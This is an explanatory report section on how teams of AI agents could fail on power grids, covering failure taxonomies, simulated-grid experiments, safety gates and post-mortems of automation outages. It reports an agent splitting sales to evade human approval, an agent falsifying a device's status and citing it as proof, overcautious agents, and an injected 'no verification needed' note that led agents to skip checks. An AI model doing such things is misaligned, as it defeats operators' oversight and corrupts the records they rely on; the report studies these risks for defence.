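A simpler way to sort such failures is by the agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues (2025) do this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. They divide failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals fail to work together. The four agents that left their region short of power on a hot evening are an example.
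- Conflict: agents with different goals harm one another or everybody else. Two regions' agents might each hoard reserves during a shortage that they could have survived by sharing.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people need them to compete, as in the price example.

Miscoordination matters most when all the agents have the same owner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examines this situation. It identifies six failure modes, with examples mostly from business. The table applies them to electricity, and only the Substation 7 example is the institute's own.

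| Failure mode | How it works | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes a basic error and the others build on it. | A forecasting agent misreads 300 MW of solar power as 3,000 MW. The dispatch agent shuts down gas plants and the trading agent sells the imaginary surplus. |
| Communication failure | The receiver takes a message to mean something else. | A grid agent reports that Substation 7 is "stable", and a public information agent announces that power is back. |
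| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models have the same blind spot. | Every agent misreads the same rare alarm, so none of them raises it. |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with one another instead of checking. | One agent confidently blames a high temperature reading on a faulty sensor. The others agree, and the transformer burns out. |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to account for what others know or will do. | Two agents see a 100 MW shortage coming. One starts a power station and the other buys 100 MW from a neighbour, so the region has 100 MW too much. |
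| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the system's expense. | Sales above 50 MW need human approval, so a trading agent that earns credit for revenue splits a large sale into blocks of 49 MW. |

In the Substation 7 case, the grid agent correctly reported that the substation was "stable", meaning that it was no longer about to fail, but it still couldn't carry a full load. The public information agent told residents they could use power normally. Thousands switched on appliances at once, which overloaded the substation and caused a worse blackout. The mixed-motives example adapts a business case in which an agent split its orders into $9,999 purchases to stay below a $10,000 approval limit. Such an agent would avoid human approval without breaking the rule as written.

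Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, as the battery agents were when they overcorrected together. Darius and colleagues reach the same conclusion and cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who identified two ways this can happen. Safe components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, as when two agents draw on the same battery, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection, as with the message about Substation 7. Testing each agent separately can miss both problems.

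### When agents have different owners

The 2025 analysis assumes that one organisation controls every agent, which is unrealistic for a continental grid. The Australian government therefore funded a follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which defines three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Each tier keeps the problems of the one before it and adds new ones.

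Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. The telecoms company Telstra, for example, has trialled agents that detect an outage and move critical network applications to working hardware. The main dangers are miscoordination and errors that spread from one agent to the next. One remedy is the structured handoff, which replaces free text with a form that has fixed fields. If the message about Substation 7 had included a field for the maximum safe load, the public information agent would have had either a number to publish or, if the field was empty, a reason to stop and ask for one.

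Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government summary from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators work within a common framework. An electricity market with agents from competing companies would fit this tier. The companies' interests differ, so collusion and conflict become possible. A company that sees only its own agent's bids can't detect collusion across the market. The summary therefore suggests that participants share monitoring data and that automatic circuit breakers respond to suspicious patterns, such as synchronised price changes.

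Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may not know who controls the others. The summary's example is a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many agents. On a grid, an attacker could register 10,000 fictitious home batteries, promise 5 kW from each and leave the operator 50 MW short at the evening peak. Preventing this requires a reliable way to link each agent to a real owner. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the identity registers and reputation systems needed for such environments are not yet widely established. A utility could restrict its own agents to narrow tasks, but it couldn't build these shared registers and reputation systems alone.

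Some experiments outside infrastructure support parts of this analysis. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of multi-agent system failures. Another study covered more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Because this figure only covers cases where both are wrong, it can't replace the shared portion in the common-cause formula. It does mean that agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it appears.

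A public experiment called the AI Village shows how persistent a shared error can be. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then treated the file as proof that the list had existed and spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was imaginary. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models to reduce shared errors, but they point out that the Village's agents already ran on different models and the error spread anyway.

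### What expert agreement is worth

According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks. Field experience with such interactions is limited, however. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The companies they describe include online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, but no grid operators.

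A Delphi study collects opinions more formally, by having experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. In a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, some participants thought multi-agent risk amplifies other risks. If they are right, ranking risks one by one will tend to understate multi-agent risk. The misread solar forecast, for example, might count as an ordinary reliability problem, even though the other agents turned a wrong number into a power shortage. The Delphi method also makes agreement harder to interpret, because experts who move towards the group's answer may have learned something or simply conformed.

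The scenario reports are not independent either. Darius and colleagues name Hammond and colleagues' report as the closest to their own and generalise many of the risks it describes. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report cites Hammond and colleagues for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and all four of its authors also worked on the 2026 report. A mistaken assumption in the earliest report could therefore reappear in the rest.

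A scenario may be unlikely as a whole even if every step is plausible. For herding to cause a blackout, the four market steps must happen and the price swing must then overload the grid. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 50% per step, it has a 3% chance. Darius and colleagues give no probability for any step, so readers can't tell which figure is closer. But a low probability for this chain wouldn't make the grid safe, because any one of many possible chains could cause a blackout.

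## Experiments with AI agents on simulated grids and plants

Simulations, unlike the scenarios, can show how often something goes wrong. Most of the experiments below use small standard networks that engineers name by their number of buses, such as "IEEE 30-bus". A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. A power-flow program calculates the voltage at each bus and the load on each line, and every value outside its limit counts as a violation.

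### Repairing a faulty grid

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the repair work among five agents. One reads the network and lists the violations, a planner chooses what to do, and an executor tries the plan on a copy of the network. A validator then recalculates the flows and, if the plan made things worse, restores the copy to its earlier state, and the planner tries again. The fifth agent writes an explanation.

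The planner could switch lines, use batteries or cut off some demand. The team tested six language models as the planner in seven scenarios, on networks of up to 69 buses. The hardest scenario began with 29 violations. A run succeeded only if it removed every violation. Four models always succeeded, while the two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44% of runs.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the planner could place a battery at any bus and use it immediately, while a real control room can use only batteries that have already been built. Zhang and colleagues call the project exploratory and leave a comparison with standard optimisation software to future work, so such software might have done just as well.

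GridDebugAgent, a case study in the smart-grid tutorial by Rojas and colleagues, scored lower. This single agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposes a repair, applies it in the open-source simulator pandapower, recalculates the power flows and tries again if violations remain. The test had 39 cases, 13 on each of three networks, including line outages, equipment failures and imbalances between supply and demand.

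| Network | Cases fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |
| Total | 17 of 39 | 497 | 237 |

The same model fixed 3 of the 39 cases and left 475 violations when it proposed a single repair for each without access to the simulator. GridDebugAgent had both a simulator and repeated attempts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

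GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably repair more. The decline with network size is more worrying, because real grids have thousands of buses. GridDebugAgent needed an average of 13 tool calls on the smallest network and 42.5 on the largest, where runs began to hit the limit of 50 steps.

Other tests in the tutorial compare language models that do the arithmetic themselves with models that pass it to specialised software. When GPT-5.5 worked out the flows on a 118-bus network itself, its answers were wrong by an average of 99 MW per line. When pandapower did the arithmetic, the average error was 0.0025 MW. GPT-4o wrote charging schedules for electric cars at a site with a 50 kW limit, but the schedules peaked at 77 kW on average. They looked cheaper than the true optimum only because they left cars short of energy. When the model passed the same problem to an optimiser,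 it matched the optimum on all 20 test days.

### Finding the dangerous outage

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, tested whether agents could find a grid's weaknesses before a line fails. The test network had 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 pairs that could fail at once. An agent could simulate up to 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. A program hidden from the agent calculated the outcomes for all 1,035 pairs and scored the report.

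Across eight versions of the network, an agent built on GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule of simulating the pairs whose lines already carried the most power found 52%. The agent had a tool that ranked pairs in exactly this way, so it could have matched the rule by working down the list.

The other agents had more basic problems. The agent built on Command-R found some of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the four tested language models tried to make the network safer, although each had a tool for changing the generators' output.

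The hidden program matters because a well-written report can leave out the worst outage without readers being able to tell. Mylonas and colleagues therefore credit an agent for a dangerous pair only if it both reported the pair and ran the simulation that supports the claim.

### A home in a power cut

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) put nine language models in charge of one test home. The home's devices were simulated, but it ran on Home Assistant, software that millions of real homes use. Before a power cut, the agent had to charge the electric car, which doubled as a backup battery. During the cut it had to keep critical devices running, and afterwards return everything to its earlier state.

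The cut came with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. Each of nine models was tested on 15 variations of each case under two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs. An optimiser wrote the second set by revising the first to improve the agents' performance. The table gives averages for six of the models.

| Model | Faults fixed, original instructions | Faults fixed, revised instructions | Critical demand met, original | Critical demand met, revised |
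|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% | 94% | 93% | 77% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% | 94% | 84% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% | 89% | 96% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 29% | 95% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| gpt-5-nano | 20% | 13% | 93% | 89% |

The word "unpredictable" in the title partly describes the spread between models, which fixed from 20% to 96% of faults under the original instructions. It also fits the effect of revising those instructions, which made most agents better at saving the car's battery but clearly reduced the supply to critical devices in six of the nine models. A utility that revised its instructions to make its agents better at one task could easily make them worse at another.

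The mistakes were also hard to foresee. One agent switched off the fridge, which the home's records marked as critical. Another treated a disaster alert as a software bug and began writing a bug report. A third followed a rule meant for the power cut and left the car uncharged after the power returned. But the study ran each combination only once, so the data don't show whether an agent would behave differently if it faced the same power cut again.

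The agent built on gpt-5-mini made a more serious kind of error. When a television plug failed to reconnect, the agent changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and later used that status as proof that the plug was working. This hardly matters for a television, but if an agent did the same with a circuit breaker, the control room and every other agent would be working from a false record.

The experiment also leaves out the grid beyond the house. Agents scored higher if they charged the car quickly after a warning, which is sensible for one home. If 100,000 homes each drew an extra 7 kW after the same warning, demand would rise by 700 MW just as operators were preparing for trouble. Han and colleagues found this kind of synchronised demand in their simulated households.

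Hostile messages can also cause teams of agents to fail. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five agents ran a simulated nuclear control room, and such messages led them to lose a critical safety function in roughly one session in ten.

### How a safety gate works

Since agents make such mistakes, most designs place a safety gate between the agent and the equipment. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives a clear example:

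1. The agent proposes an action from a fixed list. It can change a generator's output, open a line, cut off some demand or do nothing.
2. The gate rejects the command if it is badly formed, for example if it names a line that doesn't exist.
3. The gate applies the command to a computer model of the grid's present state and calculates the resulting flows.
4. If every limit holds, the gate releases the command. Otherwise the equipment does nothing, and the gate sends a person the list of limits that the action would have broken.

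The agent has no login for the equipment, so it can't bypass the gate. The gate checks only the physical result of a proposed action, not the agent's reasons for it, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help an unsafe command pass.

Rafy tested the gate on a 14-bus network in 500 trials. A random generator proposed the actions instead of a language model, and 421 of them were unsafe. A check of the commands' format let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through. The gate let through none of the unsafe actions, and its check typically took less than a millisecond.

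The result of zero is almost guaranteed, as Rafy points out. The experiment used the same model of the grid to decide which actions were unsafe and to run the gate, so the gate's decisions had to match the experiment's definition of unsafe. The result confirms that the software follows its own rule. Grid-Agent's validator had the same advantage because it tested each plan on an exact copy of the simulated grid.

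A more realistic test gave the gate wrong information. When the lines could carry 20% less than the records stated, the gate approved 30% of the unsafe actions. Even when they could carry only 5% less, it approved 10%. Errors of up to 20% in measured demand had less effect, with 5.6% of unsafe actions approved, because readings that were too high partly cancelled out those that were too low. The line ratings were all too high, so their errors did not cancel out.

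Suppose the records for the five-line city from the theory section put each line's limit at 105 MW. An agent proposes taking one line out of service for maintenance. The gate calculates that the other four will carry 100 MW each and approves. But if the true limit is 20% lower, at 84 MW, all four will overload.

### When the gate shares the agent's mistake

An agent working from the same records would have made the same mistake about the lines, so its agreement with the gate would be no evidence that the action was safe. The common-cause calculation shows the general problem, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measures the effect for safety gates.

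A clerical error can lead the gate to approve an unsafe action. Local power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation normally connects to one of them, which the utility notes in its records. Suppose a 120-volt supply may not exceed 126 volts, phase A is at 122 volts, and phase B is at 125. The owner of a solar installation asks to export more power, which will raise the voltage on its phase by 2 volts. The records list the installation on phase A, but it is actually on phase B. Using the records, the agent calculates a new voltage of 124 and proposes to allow the export. The gate makes the same calculation and approves, and phase B rises to 127 volts, above the limit.

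Xia tested this on a 123-bus network with 26 solar installations. The simulation had a "true" grid, which the gates couldn't see, and a separate model for the operator, built from records and measurements. Xia generated 1,654 requests to export more solar power. All the requests would bring the voltage close to the limit, where a gate's decision is hardest, and about half were unsafe.

A standard gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests when its data was correct and 42% when one phase label was wrong. After an attacker corrupted the data from the solar installations, the gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests, even though it included the usual tests for bad data. With uncorrupted data, it would have rejected nearly all of them.

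### Independent readings

Xia's remedy is to give the gate evidence that the agent's data can't affect. Before approving a request, the gate reads the voltage from four customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel. It then adds the rise that it expects the action to cause:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit

This rule lets an engineer calculate its largest possible error. If a meter reads at most 0.5 volts too low and the predicted rise is at most 0.2 volts too small, an approved action can't push the voltage at that meter above 126.7 volts, whatever the other data show. The rule doesn't limit the voltage at places without a meter, so the gate reads the meters where the action's predicted effect is largest.

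A further check, the trial step, catches errors in the predicted rise. The gate allows a quarter or half of the requested increase and compares the change at the meters with the prediction. In the phase example, half the increase should raise phase A by 1 volt. If phase A doesn't move, the gate rejects the rest of the request and refers it to a person.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
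|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Standard, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Standard, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Independent meters and trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

However, the best gate also rejected 22% of the safe requests. Every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit, or about 1.3 volts, so a meter that read slightly too high could block it. False rejections were much rarer further from the limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. A wider safety margin performed much worse, rejecting half of the safe requests and still approving most of the unsafe ones when the data were corrupt.

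Independent meters helped less with the wrong phase label because they aren't fully independent of it. The gate chooses its meters using the utility's records, which also list each meter's phase. In the example, it would mostly read meters on phase A, where nothing was wrong. The trial step reduced unsafe approvals from 28% to 12%. Most of the remaining failures involved the smaller trial step, whose effect was hard to distinguish from ordinary meter error.

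How the gate uses the readings matters as much as where they come from. Utilities normally feed all their measurements into a state estimator, a program that combines them to estimate the voltage everywhere. Xia gave such an estimator the same four meter readings that the direct check used, and adjusted both systems to reject safe requests at a similar rate. The estimator then approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%.

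The estimator did worse because it averaged the good readings with the bad data. Suppose the corrupted estimate is 123 volts, an uncompromised meter reads 125.5, and the requested action would add 1 volt. The direct check adds that volt to the meter reading, gets 126.5, and rejects the request. In Xia's tests, the extra readings typically removed only 16% of the error. Here that would raise the estimate to 123.4 volts and the forecast to 124.4, so the estimator would approve the request.

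These results weakened when Xia let the attacker tailor the corrupted data to each gate and tested that data on new cases. At first, the gate with independent meters approved 87% of the unsafe requests because its prediction of the voltage rise still depended on data from the solar installations. After Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own commands instead, the gate approved 20%, while the estimator with the same meter readings approved 78%. Few of the gate's failures were large. Among requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the gate approved 1.7% and the estimator 43%.

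A 20% failure rate is still far too high for a gate to be the only protection. The 87% also shows that designers can miss a shared input even when they set out to avoid shared data, as Xia did. A utility that bought such a gate would need to trace the source of every input the gate used, including the inputs to the gate's own model.

### Agents that check for themselves

Xia also replaced the automatic requests with agents built on three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents could read the independent meters but didn't have to. Xia expected them to rely on the corrupted estimate, as the standard gate had.

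Without any gate, the agents read the meters in at least 89% of the runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with corrupted data broke the voltage limit. A simple program that relied on the estimate would have broken it every time. The agents were also more cautious than they needed to be. When requests were safe and the data correct, they allowed 68% to 76% of the extra power, while the simple program with the new gate allowed 96%.

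But the agents didn't always check carefully. When the data included a note that no verification was needed, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Wrong phase labels led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet in 23 unsafe requests each. Putting the checking procedure in the instructions didn't reliably help. Haiku then had one violation and Sonnet had four, although with numbers this small the differences could easily be due to chance.

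The gate with independent meters blocked all 261 unsafe requests with corrupted data and all but one of the 69 with wrong phase labels.

In a further test, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool they could call. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce the models' violations, because the gate had wrongly approved almost all the remaining ones. The requirement made a difference only for a simple program that never called the gate when the check was optional, reducing its violations from 72 to zero.

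So for a careful agent, improving the gate helps more than tightening the rule about using it. The reason to make the gate compulsory is that a utility can't be sure its agents will stay careful after an update or an unusual message. These results come from one family of models, with about 50 cases per condition, so they don't show that other agents would check as often.

### From test networks to a continent

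The largest network in any of these experiments has 123 buses, while the model of the Polish grid in Korkali and colleagues' study of cascades has 2,383. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which tests a gate for a learned controller, describes a network with 59 lines as large-scale. Most of these papers are preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed. The people who designed each repair agent or gate also designed its tests.

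The experiments also have too few agents to test most of the dangers described in the scenario studies. Grid-Agent's five agents worked in turn on one plan, and Rafy's and Xia's gates checked one request at a time. If two agents from different suppliers each ask to raise the voltage on the same line by 3 volts, from 122 to 125, a gate that checks both requests against the present voltage will approve both, and the line will reach 128 volts. A gate could prevent this by handling requests in order and updating its model after each one, but requests to different owners' gates would still need coordination.

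No real operators took part in these studies. When a gate passes a request to a person, the experiments count the request as blocked. They don't measure whether a tired dispatcher with 200 such requests would read them properly or approve them all.

None of the experiments included a cascade across a continent. Rafy and Xia both calculate the grid's state after it has settled, so their gates would miss the brief swings that Schäfer and colleagues modelled. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so Xia's gate could check a planned change to solar output but would be far too slow to check an agent's response to a cascade already under way.

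## Outages of automated systems already in service

A post-mortem is an operator's or regulator's published investigation of a failure, usually with a detailed timeline. The post-mortems and early findings below cover failures of conventional automation, with no AI agent identified as the cause. They are still useful evidence about teams of AI agents because most of these failures arose from interactions between several controllers, each following its own rules.

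### Amazon's missing addresses

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted its cloud region in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. The right addresses change often as machines fail or AWS adds new ones, so AWS leaves the updates to two kinds of program. The Planner checks which machines are healthy and periodically writes a plan listing the machines to use and each one's share of the traffic. The Enactors copy the latest plan into DNS. AWS ran three Enactors independently, in separate groups of data centres, so that the others could carry on if one failed.

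Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in force. It then worked through a list of services, and tried again whenever another Enactor was updating the same one. The outage happened in this order (the plan numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts to apply it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every service.
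3. Enactor B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 150.
4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB and writes plan 100 over plan 150. Its check was correct when it made it, but is now out of date.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is old. DynamoDB is now using plan 100, so all its addresses in the region disappear.

The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS if one crashed, but not if the record they all shared was faulty.

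Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The programs followed fixed rules, and no AI agent caused the fault. Tests of one Enactor at a time would probably have missed it, since neither Enactor did anything wrong on its own. The obvious remedy is to repeat the check at the moment an Enactor writes.

### The second and third failures

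Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 am, just over two and a half hours after they disappeared. But most of the outage was still to come, because the database's return set off a new failure in EC2, which rents out virtual servers.

EC2's management software has to hold a lease on a physical machine before it can start new virtual servers there. A lease is a short-lived record that the software renews every few minutes, using DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring since DynamoDB failed, and when it came back, the software tried to renew them across the whole region. The queue was so long that renewals timed out before they finished, and the software added them to the queue again. If the software could handle 100 renewals a second and each timed out after a minute, it would clear a backlog of 5,000 in 50 seconds, but most renewals in a backlog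 of 50,000 would time out before it reached them.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management software, which cleared the queues by 5:28 am. New virtual servers could then start, but another backlog delayed the network settings they needed to connect.

The delay in turn disrupted the load balancers, which spread requests across servers and regularly test whether each one is healthy. They put new servers into service before the network settings arrived, so healthy servers failed the test, dropped out and came back when they passed the next one. This repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which began to move traffic away from whole groups of data centres, removing working capacity. Engineers solved the problem at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic switching.

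AWS also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It could do this because an address record keeps working for a while without updates. A grid operator that disabled its dispatch software would immediately need another way to match supply to demand.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), begins its account with one large sell order. A trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

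Limiting sales to a small share of trading volume is a weak safeguard because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. Every resale added to the volume, so the sell program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

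FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* reports that volume in the worst half-hour was ten times the average. The 9% rule set sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so a rise from 10,000 to 100,000 trades in a minute would raise sales in the next minute from 900 to 9,000, even if no new buyers had arrived. The programs followed fixed trading rules, and the investigation did not attribute the crash to an AI agent.

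The fall in the futures market ended when the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway. But the shares traded on other exchanges without this kind of pause, and according to CME's testimony, futures and shares fell almost in tandem until the pause, when the futures stopped falling and the shares kept falling steeply.

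According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the pause, but far fewer orders were waiting than before the crash. Another large sale could therefore have moved prices more than usual.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A 45-minute software fault on 1 August 2012, which involved no AI agent, cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, describes how the fault happened.

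Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a 2005 change had moved the code that counted the shares traded, so the function kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the server.

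Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen produced no alarms, didn't display account limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the servers. A connected limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately, because the unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. They reached about $6.65 billion.

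The firm also had no procedure for halting the servers, so technicians looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on the old function on those servers too. The removal would have been sensible if the new code had been at fault. According to the SEC, technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate later would have cost Knight little, since a broker that stops sending orders mainly just loses business.

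### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a briefing on the official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel of 49 experts blamed a combination of factors, none of which was an AI agent.

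The key to the cascade is reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. A solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units if it cut its output to 50 MW, and the voltage would rise. If the voltage goes too high, the plant disconnects to protect its equipment. It then absorbs no reactive power, which raises the voltage at neighbouring plants and may disconnect them too.

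Operators had unintentionally made this more likely. In the half-hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid, and operators in Spain and France responded by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an analysis of the full 472-page report, explains that these measures calmed the swings but raised the voltage in Spain and Portugal. The voltage was still within its limits at that point. The collapse then took less than a minute and a half:

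| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise in many places. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
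| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses. |

Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, because the swings had briefly made the voltage too low. In Spain, a person had to decide to reconnect each reactor and then switch it by hand. The transformers that adjust voltage automatically were also slow, because engineers build in delays to prevent unnecessary switching. The first large disconnection came 57 seconds after the voltage started to rise, and the grids began to fall out of step 22 seconds later. Bialek (2026), in slides for a talk at Cambridge, points out that the rise in voltage was not unexpected.

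The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed to cut off customers when there is too little power, and this cascade began with too much voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the blackout.

The blackout is therefore partly evidence for automation. The panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically because people were too slow, but this doesn't require AI agents. Shenzhen's model takes ten to twenty seconds to check a switching order. An agent that took that long over each order might have connected a few reactors in time, but a simple device that measures the local voltage could act sooner.

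Fixed rules also caused much of the damage. Protection systems disconnected some plants at a lower voltage than the regulations allowed, or disconnected them instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Official monitoring rules were also too slow for this kind of event. According to a section of the final report reposted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. The European scale for grid incidents counts high voltage only after 30 seconds, so it registered no voltage violation in Spain.

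### The US outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave the suspicion official support on Fox News. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), he repeated an unnamed technology industry contact's theory that AI which repairs its own code had overwhelmed older systems. He offered no evidence for the theory and also described the outages as unrelated.

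On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost a day. According to the company's preliminary findings, summarised in Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), a July update had introduced a bug into the gateway servers, which handle incoming requests. About 14% of the servers' capacity was already unavailable, and Microsoft had just moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. When servers began to fail, software automatically moved their users to the remaining ones, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

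This is load redistribution, as in the five-line city. With 14% of the capacity gone, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more, before taking on any traffic from Teams. Microsoft found no evidence of AI interference, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026).

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for nearly five hours after communications between its control centres failed. The transport secretary said that a contractor had put a new router into service in Arkansas and that data had flooded the network. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its banking outage on 16 November.

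Some of these findings were provisional when the latest reports appeared. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* notes that the FAA had not yet published the cause of the router failure and that Microsoft planned a final report for 20 November. On 22 November, *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reported The Guardian's conclusion that the outages were coincidental glitches. The experts it cites blame old infrastructure and the rapid pace of software repairs, now that AI models find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. If they are right, AI contributed indirectly by increasing the number of hurried changes. But no published explanation mentions such a repair, and no company or agency has reported that an AI agent caused its outage.

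### Circuit breakers and rate limits

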